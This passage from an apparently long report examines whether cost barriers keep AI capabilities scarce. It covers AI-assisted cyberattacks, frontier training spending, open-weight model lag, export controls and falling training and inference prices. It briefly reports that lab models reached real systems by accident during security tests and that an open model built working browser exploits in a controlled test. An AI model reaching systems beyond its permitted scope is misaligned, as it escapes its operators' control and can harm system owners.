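The definitions also differ, because the NCSC's post and the list of incidents cover attacks that use AI, while the poll covered incidents of any kind. If 10 of 100 monthly attacks use AI and the attackers behind 30 others switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks quadruple but the total stays at 100. Some of the rise may come from attackers switching tools in this way. The NCSC also says the agents are easy to detect at present, which makes it easier to recognise an attack as AI-assisted.

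The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) gives an earlier baseline for the most serious attacks, reporting that Britain's rate of nationally significant incidents had stayed roughly steady from October 2025 until the NCSC's conference in 2026. Most of these incidents now came from hostile governments, which had never depended on cheap AI. The November post gave no new figure to compare with that rate.

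### The barrier and the harm

By November 2026, attackers had bypassed the cost barrier for everyday hacking. They could download an open model or buy resold access instead of training a model or paying a leading developer's prices. They also didn't need a model as strong as Mythos. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Basic methods were also mostly enough when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems by accident during security tests over the summer.

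It is still unclear whether attackers can now find unknown flaws in heavily tested software with little expert help, as Mythos did in April. The main obstacle was always restricted access, not the price of a search, and nobody has shown that attackers can get around it with an open model.

It is also unclear whether cheaper hacking has caused the harm people expected. AI-assisted attacks have increased, and some have been serious. In October, attackers reportedly used one of the new tools to compromise the European Commission. But no count yet shows a proportional rise in total attacks or in the damage from them.

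Defenders' head start may be part of the reason. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that major organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Each disclosure lets users protect themselves, but it also alerts attackers to a flaw they can exploit against anyone slow to install the fix. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more for now, because defenders cannot yet rely on AI to act by itself. Horne's warning was about the months after November, so nobody can check it yet.

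## Staying at the frontier: where the cost barrier has held

Unlike the attackers in the NCSC's post, who needed only a good enough model, a company that wants to lead the field needs a better model than anyone else's. Cost arguments have held up best here. No developer with a small budget has taken the lead in general capability and kept it.

*Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) compares ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Open-weight models caught up with the leading closed models several times between 2023 and 2026, with DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, but none moved materially ahead.

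### What the lead costs now

The most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the record cost rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, roughly doubling every year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. If the record stood at $500 million in mid-2026 and kept doubling every year, it would reach $1 billion in mid-2027, as forecast.

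The final training run is a small part of what a leading AI developer spends. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million of that to final training runs.

Yearly spending has grown even faster than the cost of single runs. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion in 2026, three times its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI.

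Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability level has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year. A follower on a constant budget still falls further behind, because the leaders benefit from the same decline and each year spend three or four times as much as the year before.

Leading AI companies can also spend money they have not yet earned. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion, and lenders had committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. A year later, the company planned to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

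Smaller rivals have less revenue to borrow against. In October 2026 Epoch AI put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese developers had combined revenue of about $11 billion, including $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### Ten times less compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether a company could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Some companies have even less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. Greater efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

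Money also helps a company invent better algorithms. New methods need testing, which takes compute, and some save more at large scale. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the leaders' pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. A poorer company might still invent better algorithms, because scarcity pushes its researchers to look for savings, and DeepSeek found several. A leader may also avoid risky methods because a failed run costs it more. But modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

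Copying looks more promising. Epoch AI's best example is RoseTTAFold, a rival to DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2. A small academic team built it within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 V100 chips, which would cost about $65,000 at the $1.50 per chip-hour that Li used for GPT-3.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it, scoring 80.3% against 90.2% on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute, 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP against 3 × 10^21, but the estimate depends on how fast the chips are assumed to have run. At the speed Li assumed for the same chip, the total would be 4.3 × 10^21, more than AlphaFold 2 used. Either figure for RoseTTAFold is around a hundredth of GPT-3's training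 compute, so a university could afford to try.

Language models are harder to copy before the leader improves on them. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of finding out what works. Leaders copy too, and may do it faster. Several companies followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months, but Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic, one of the richest, needed only about two weeks.

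Distillation favours followers, but Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute they need by a factor of several, not ten. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete at the frontier. It calls the evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change this.

Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough check. It includes estimates of training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

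| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26, speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | unknown | 153.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Moonshot got within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 a year, it accounts for a factor of about 3 over that period. The remaining factor of about 4 would come from distillation, copying and Moonshot's own ideas, which fits Epoch AI's guess. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 by then, so GPT-5 was no longer the leading model.

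Grok 4 shows that compute does not guarantee the lead either. If the estimates are right, xAI used more than seven times as much as OpenAI and got a lower score.

### How many months behind

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another combined score, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of the best open models by finding when a closed model had first matched their scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

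K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a launch-day figure is lower than the lag users face for most of the year.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day. It found a lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. But its test favors open models. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and it counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months.

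The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily for public tests, which Epoch AI also gives as a reason its estimate could be too low.

How far open models lag also varies by subject. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* reports that they went from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, but fell somewhat further behind on most other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete, measured in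 hours of human work.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, on the day of K3.1 Pro's weights release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Doubleword | average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months |
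| Barry | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is not clearly growing. Epoch AI's average rose by a month, but Doubleword's stayed almost flat, and Raschka's launch-day figures went up and down: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. A single release can change the result by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 at 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and R1 cut that by more than half within weeks. The newsletter Interconnects judged that K3 shortened the lag from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

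Such jumps make trends unreliable. In June 2026 Doubleword extended one trend and predicted that the gap would close on 3 December, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. In a similar forecast based on Mozilla's data, open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends lasted, because the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

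All these measurements leave out models that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The leaders' real advantage may therefore be larger, especially if they use their best models to speed up their own research.

### A barrier built on purpose

The US government has tried to raise the cost of computing for Chinese developers through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's own chipmakers are also behind, so a Chinese company with enough money may still be unable to buy enough good chips.

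Chinese developers can, however, rent Nvidia's chips in data centres outside China without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely lost access to chips abroad.

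Less frequent releases could increase Moonshot's average lag. As a rough calculation, suppose Moonshot is three months behind on the day of each release and nobody else publishes a better open model in between. With a release every six months, its lag runs from three months to nine and averages six. With one release a year, it runs from three to 15 and averages nine. Slower training could also make each new model weaker at launch. But other companies, some of them American, also publish open models, so the average lag for all open models would rise by less.

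Smuggling is another way around the controls. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical for AI servers. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap represents roughly 21,000 to 40,000 servers. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling but not proof of it.

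That is a lot of hardware, but Anthropic spent about as much on compute and infrastructure every month in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison understates the hardware's value, because servers last for years. If the trade data reflect smuggling, some hardware has got past the controls, but not enough for Chinese developers to match the leaders' supply.

It is unclear how much of the lag comes from the controls and how much from smaller revenues. DeepSeek's chief executive blamed chips rather than money, but his company now earns a small fraction of what Anthropic does. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap in computing power was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but was less sure about the longer run. It quoted Z.ai's Tang Jie, who warned that the gap between US and Chinese AI might be "actually widening". The November rule was two weeks old when Raschka measured the lag,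 which was too soon for the rule to have had an effect.

### Will cheap models inherit the earth?

Neil Thompson, who in 2020 helped estimate the price of reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, has more recently argued that diminishing returns will help small developers. His paper with Hans Gundlach and Jayson Lynch, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predicts that cheap models will eventually perform nearly as well as the best ones. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, sets out the argument.

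Two developers each start with $1,000. The leader's budget grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, while the "meek" developer's never changes. Both train on the same kind of data and share all progress in chips and algorithms. The comparison uses the loss in predicting the next word, where lower is better. In simplified form,

loss = E + k × C^(−γ)

Here C is effective compute, E is the lowest loss that any model can reach, k is a constant, and γ is about 0.15 in the best-known fit. If shared progress multiplies what a dollar buys by g each year, the difference in loss after t years is proportional to

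g^(−γt) × (1 − 3.6^(−γt))

The part in brackets grows towards 1 as the leader outspends its rival. The other part shrinks towards 0 as both approach the floor. The difference therefore rises and then falls. In the brief, algorithms double the value of compute every eight months and chips improve twofold every two years, so g is 4 and the difference peaks after about three and a half years.

The same assumptions imply that the meek developer falls further behind in time. Its effective compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and the leader's by 4 × 3.6 = 14.4, so it takes ten years to reach the level the leader reached after 5.2 years. At that point its model can be nearly five years behind the leader's and still be almost as good by this measure.

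The lag of a few months in late 2026 does not test this directly, because Moonshot and DeepSeek are not low-budget developers. They have revenues of about $1 billion a year and train very large models. Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 is a better test. It cost $672 in July 2024, so less than $1,000 was enough to roughly match frontier performance from more than five years earlier.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson could still be right that the remaining difference will stop mattering, and for easy work it already has. Mozilla judges that an open model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, while closed models reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months earlier. Long tasks magnify small differences between models. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps finishes a 200-step task 13% of the time, while one that makes a fatal mistake in 0.5% of steps finishes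 it 37% of the time.

The researchers also name conditions under which their model may fail. One is a contest between opponents, where a slight edge can decide the result. Another is when AI models train on synthetic data or on examples chosen as they learn, which may let them go beyond imitating people. Reinforcement learning already works partly in this way. Interconnects describes the result so far as "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Customers pay for the difference, since OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much as China's six leading developers, though trust and market access also affect those sales.

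### The verdict

The argument that a developer cannot stay at the frontier on a small budget has held up to December 2026. Altman's remark has held up only if it is read this way. Developers with around a tenth of the leaders' compute have come within months of them, but nobody has come close by training a model from scratch on $10 million. The meek models argument is a reason to expect the differences to shrink eventually, but neither the lag in months nor the leaders' revenues show that they have shrunk for the hardest work.

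The cost barrier protects a company's lead far better than it keeps any particular ability scarce. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, it still used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

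## How fast costs fall, and how the cases compare

Stories such as Karpathy's $672 copy of GPT-2 spread because they are surprising, so they may exaggerate how fast costs usually fall. Measurements across many models are less prone to this. Their estimates of the yearly fall in training compute needed for a fixed capability level range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. For the price of running a model, the main estimates range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 13 a year.

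### Training: between 3 and 60 times a year

The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and other researchers. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted Wikipedia and news text. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, amount of training data and date, using the date as a proxy for better methods. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, which corresponds to factors of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

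Word prediction is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the sets of tests overlap, the fit can compare GPT-4 with a much later model even if the two share no tests.

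The next step was to relate capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and his co-authors estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models in one generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

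e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k, because the less capability extra compute adds, the more of the progress must come from better algorithms. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4 a year, using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, which were not always the most capable, and this raised the central estimate to 9.

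MIRI sorted models into bands of capability and measured how fast the compute needed to reach each band fell. In three of the bands, it fell by a factor of between 16 and 26 a year. A commenter thought this rate was reasonable or slightly high for the fall in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but too high as a measure of algorithmic progress.

| Estimate | Performance measured | Yearly factor |
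|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | word prediction | 3 (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 38 benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 38 benchmarks | 9 (3 to 40) |
| Epoch AI's essay | a judgement from several studies | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | benchmark scores, by band | 16 to 60 |

An actor who needs the required compute to fall a thousandfold would wait 6.3 years if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, 3.9 years if by a factor of 6, and 1.7 years if by a factor of 60.

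The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A developer can raise benchmark scores by training on similar questions or by distilling a stronger model, without improving word prediction much. Ho and his co-authors left distilled models out of their 2024 study for this reason, and their data stopped in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. MIRI measured how quickly later developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, but it is what matters for most cost arguments.

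Scale is another reason. Josephson and his team added known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, and calculated how much extra compute the model would have needed without them. Three methods that help at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. This is a one-off gain from techniques that researchers developed over several years, not a yearly rate. From the published literature, the team estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. Josephson guesses that about 99% of the gains so far came from methods that need a lot of compute to be effective.

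If Josephson is right, anyone who measures progress on small models will underestimate it, and a university that trains small models will benefit less from it than a large company. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varies. Josephson's experiments covered only pre-training, on one small model, and left out gains from better data.

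### The price of a benchmark score

Running costs are easier to study, because companies publish their prices. For *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and two colleagues recovered price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive. They multiplied each model's price per token by the tokens it had used on a benchmark, and then fitted

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

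The logit stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain, and c is the rate at which the price changes at a constant score. The analysis excluded every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since few buyers would choose it. For science and mathematics questions, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The result for programming was similar, but it was based on only 19 models. When the excluded models were included, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of 2.

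To find out why prices fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately. Any hosting company can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After allowing for cheaper chips, their prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. Sellers of closed models had also cut their profit margins.

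The price of reaching a given score fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band of scores and 1.7 a year in the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA coincided with higher spending per test.

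Epoch AI's estimate is higher. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year (1 / 0.53^4 ≈ 12.7). It fell faster for mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and more slowly for game puzzles, by a factor of 7 to 10.

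Prices fall more slowly as a capability ages. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter when somebody first reaches it, an annual rate of 75-fold. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, an annual rate of 4.7-fold. They suggest that prices fall fastest at first because companies can charge a premium only until competitors catch up. If the slowdown is steady, the price of a new score falls about 37-fold in the first year and ninefold in the second.

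Prices can also stay flat for a long time. On the difficult mathematics problems of FrontierMath, costs changed little from 2025 into 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

### The 725-fold example

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a model they call o3, which OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. It scored 75% on GPQA at about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question. They report this as a 725-fold fall in cost, which works out to about 80-fold a year.

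The date suggests o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released that day. Epoch AI's own table of models dates the full o3 to 16 April 2025, and the o3-preview that solved the ARC puzzles never went on sale.

The price of 30 cents a question is harder to explain. Maxim AI's *o3-mini Cost Calculator* lists o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens. At that price, 30 cents buys about 68,000 tokens, which is a lot of reasoning for one multiple-choice question. If o3-mini used 10,000 tokens per question, each question cost 4.4 cents and the price fell 110-fold. A drop of that size would be ordinary, since the slowing trend implies a fall of about 136-fold over the first 18 months.

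### The average price of a token

Prices have fallen far more slowly by another measure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices to build a quality-adjusted index like those statisticians use for computers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a model of constant quality fell by about 40%, or a factor of 1.7, each year (95% interval: 10% to 59%).

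A simplified calculation shows where this comes from. At any one time, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost about 1.75 times as much. Over the 18 months, the models on sale improved by 1.46 standard deviations, so at the old prices the average model of July 2026 would have cost 1.75^1.46, or about 2.3, times as much as the average model at the start. It actually cost only about a tenth more, so buyers were paying roughly half as much for the same quality.

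Zhu's index averages prices across everything on sale, while Roodman looked for the cheapest option. Suppose ten models can do a job at $10 per million tokens and an eleventh is released at $1. The lowest price falls by 90%, but Zhu's geometric mean falls by only 19%. Customers who switch to the new model get most of the benefit, and an unweighted index barely reflects their savings. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell by a factor of 7 over the year, and by a factor of more than 20 when weighted by usage. Those figures cover one marketplace and have wide margins of error.

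Part of the gap remains even when Zhu tracks the cheapest listing above a given capability level. That price fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Much of the remaining gap may come from the number of tokens used per answer. If a newer model needs far fewer tokens, an answer can cost less even though each token costs more, as happened on FrontierMath. Roodman's measure includes that saving, but a price per token does not. The two studies also cover different years and levels of ability.

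### The cost of a finished task

Token use can also push costs up. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), an analysis of 151 test runs, reports that reasoning models may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary models on the same benchmark. A buyer who switches to a reasoning model can therefore pay more per job even if each token costs less.

The first version of Zhu's paper also gave a result for the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. The November revision withdrew that result because the data did not establish it. All the token counts came from one measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, so the index could not detect a model becoming more or less concise. Results from three versions of the index ranged from a 38% yearly fall to a doubling, and none could rule out no change. The data included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest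 costs in Roodman's study, too few to test the factor of 13.

Other measures of cost per task do show a fall, though its size varies. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that in August 2026 a task at a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) includes the cost of failed attempts by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. By this measure, costs fell by a factor of 24.5 a year for the MATH problems but only 3.2 for the harder AIME competition.

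| Source | Price measured | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | a task at a given level of ability | about 30 |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | a correct answer in mathematics | 3.2 or 24.5 |
| Roodman | the cheapest way to reach a score | 13 |
| *The Price of Progress* | a benchmark score | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu | an average token of constant quality | 1.7 |

Benchmarks also leave out most of what surrounds a real job. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed to the retries, the checking and the person who signs off the result, and expected the cost of trusted work to fall much more slowly. If a job needs $10 of computing and $50 of checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing lowers the total by 15%. That total is the right figure for a cost argument about replacing human work, but it matters less to a criminal who does not mind some failures.

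### Subsidies and practised tests

Another reader of Roodman and Bye objected that investors cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), a blog post, compares the companies to drug dealers who give away the first dose and then raise the price. AI companies do run temporary promotions, as OpenAI did with its price for GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026, according to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026).

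However, a subsidy distorts the trend only if it keeps growing. Suppose the true cost falls by a factor of 5 a year and subsidies make the fall look like a factor of 13. A company that began by charging its full cost would have to charge 38% of its cost after one year, 15% after two and less than 1% after five. *The Price of Progress* also found that prices for open-weight models fell almost as fast as those for closed ones, although the companies that host open-weight models don't have to recoup the cost of expensive research. The predicted price increases had not appeared by July 2026, when the list prices of models already on sale were still falling by 7% a year in Zhu's data. Subsidies could still explain much of the price difference between any two models.

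Training on the tests is a more serious problem. Zhu checked nine of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, and six behaved differently for newer models, as they would if questions had leaked into the training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the distances between them. The yearly fall shrank from 40% to 29% in Zhu's main version, which could be due to chance, and from 59% to 32% in another version, which is too large a change to be due to chance. The second change roughly halves the rate on a logarithmic scale. A correction of that size would reduce Roodman's 13 to 3.6, but this is only an illustration because the two methods differ so much.

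### The cases side by side

Several of the cases need more than one verdict, because people read the same claim in different ways.

| Claim and date | Stated cost | What contradicted it | Main cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Go needs a large company's resources, 2017–18 | 1,700 years on one graphics card; $35 million | Facebook's model, May 2018; KataGo, June 2019 | published weights, then better training methods | bypassed, then failed; unsettled for the largest AlphaGo Zero |
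| Small groups cannot copy GPT-2, February 2019 | about $100,000 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | donated computing | bypassed |
| Only a few companies can match GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million | OPT-175B and BLOOM, mid-2022 | sponsors who published weights | held for two years, then bypassed |
| Growth in training compute will become unaffordable, 2018 and 2022 | $200 billion; later, US GDP | nothing, because growth slowed long before the limit | | unsettled |
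| A 5% error rate on ImageNet costs too much, 2020 | $100 billion | a revised estimate of $1 billion, 2022, but nobody tried | | unsettled |
| Transformative AI stays unaffordable until about 2052, 2020 | more than anyone could pay | nothing yet, though the forecast assumed slow algorithmic progress | | unsettled |
| $10 million cannot train a model like GPT-4, June 2023 | over $100 million | DeepSeek's V3, December 2024 | more efficient design and training | failed for one training run |
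| A rival must spend as much as the first developer | hundreds of millions of dollars | s1, January 2025, in competition mathematics | distillation into a strong free model | bypassed for narrow skills, held for general ability |
| o3's puzzle-solving costs more than a person, December 2024 | $26 to $4,560 a puzzle | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025; Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | far fewer tokens per answer | failed |
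| Attackers lack the resources for strong AI, 2026 | none named | the NCSC's report, November 2026 | open weights and resold access | bypassed for everyday hacking, unsettled for new flaws in well-tested software |
| A small budget cannot keep a developer at the frontier, 2023 | $10 million, later billions a year | nothing by December 2026 | leaders' spending grows fastest | held |

Five of the comparisons have a price at both ends, which allows a yearly rate:

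| Capability | First price | Later price | Interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run | $35 million | about $3,000 | 8 years | about 3, if the strengths match |
| GPT-2 | $43,000 | $73 | 7 years | 2.5 |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million | under $500,000 | 2.3 years | at least 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | over $100 million | $5.6 million | 21 months | at least 5 |
| o3's lower ARC score | $26 | $0.49 | 11 months | 76 |

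The Go figure is the least reliable, because nobody can play Jang's bot against AlphaGo Zero. If the bot is only as strong as the version trained for three days, the rate is 2.4.

Short intervals produce absurd annual rates, so the table leaves some out. KataGo came four months after ELF OpenGo and needed a fiftieth of the compute, which would be a 125,000-fold drop over a year. The price of o3's higher score fell at a rate of 2,400-fold a year, mostly because OpenAI had paid for 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

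Costs fell more slowly in the training cases than in the studies of many models. The cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, from $43,000. With algorithms improving by a factor of 3 a year and chips by 1.3, it should have fallen almost 14,000-fold, to about $3. GPT-2 is small, so it gains little from methods that need scale, and for most of that time hardly anyone was trying to make it cheaper to train. Once programmers started competing to train a small GPT-2 quickly, training time fell by a factor of more than 6 a year on unchanged hardware.

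The price of o3's lower score fell much faster than the average factor of 13 a year, but Roodman and Bye found a factor of 75 a year for newly reached scores. On this evidence, the famous cases give a roughly accurate picture of how fast costs fall, though they may still make cost arguments seem to fail more often than they do.

Ord (2025) shows how much a verdict on cost depends on its date. People had told Ord that the price of the o3 puzzles would soon drop, so he checked again in April 2025 and found that the estimate for the low setting had risen from $20 to $200. It rose only because ARC Prize had changed its price assumption, but no cheaper model matched the score until seven months later.

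### What the failures have in common

All the arguments that failed or could be bypassed concerned a fixed capability level, while none of the claims about matching the frontier has failed. Individual models don't stay ahead for long, but the lead passes between a few companies that can all pay for the next model. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, longer than any model since. A fixed capability level soon becomes widely available. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts open models that run on a home graphics card a year or less behind the best models of any kind.

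Once a model's weights were published, others could reach that model's level without paying to train it. Facebook published weights for Go seven months after DeepMind's paper, and KataGo made the training itself cheap 13 months after that. In the GPT-3 case, published weights also came before cheap training. But someone has to pay for a model before giving it away, and only companies, governments and a few well-supported volunteers have done so. No open model has yet been shown to match Mythos at finding unknown flaws, so the cost barrier may remain for that capability.

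Publishing a method had a limited effect on how soon others matched the result. Wu built on DeepMind's detailed description of AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI also described GPT-3, but nobody published a model that matched it for two years because training cost millions of dollars. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, yet DeepSeek matched o1 within months. A published method saves other labs some experiments, but they still have to pay for the final training run.

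Commercial demand for a cheaper version seems to have the most effect on how fast costs fall. Millions of people pay for reasoning models, so every developer had a reason to get the same answers from fewer tokens, and the price of matching o3's lower score fell 1,300-fold in 19 months. Nobody was selling GPT-2 in 2023, and there was so little demand for an image classifier with a 5% error rate that nobody tested the price. Go is the exception, because the largest saving came from one programmer at a trading firm who had no product to sell.

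The barriers in these cases lasted between six months and about two years when the target stayed fixed and somebody wanted to reach it. GPT-3's barrier lasted longest. The price was high, the weights were private, and OpenAI's paid service gave most users little reason to train their own model.

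## Laws and proposals that rely on cost as a barrier

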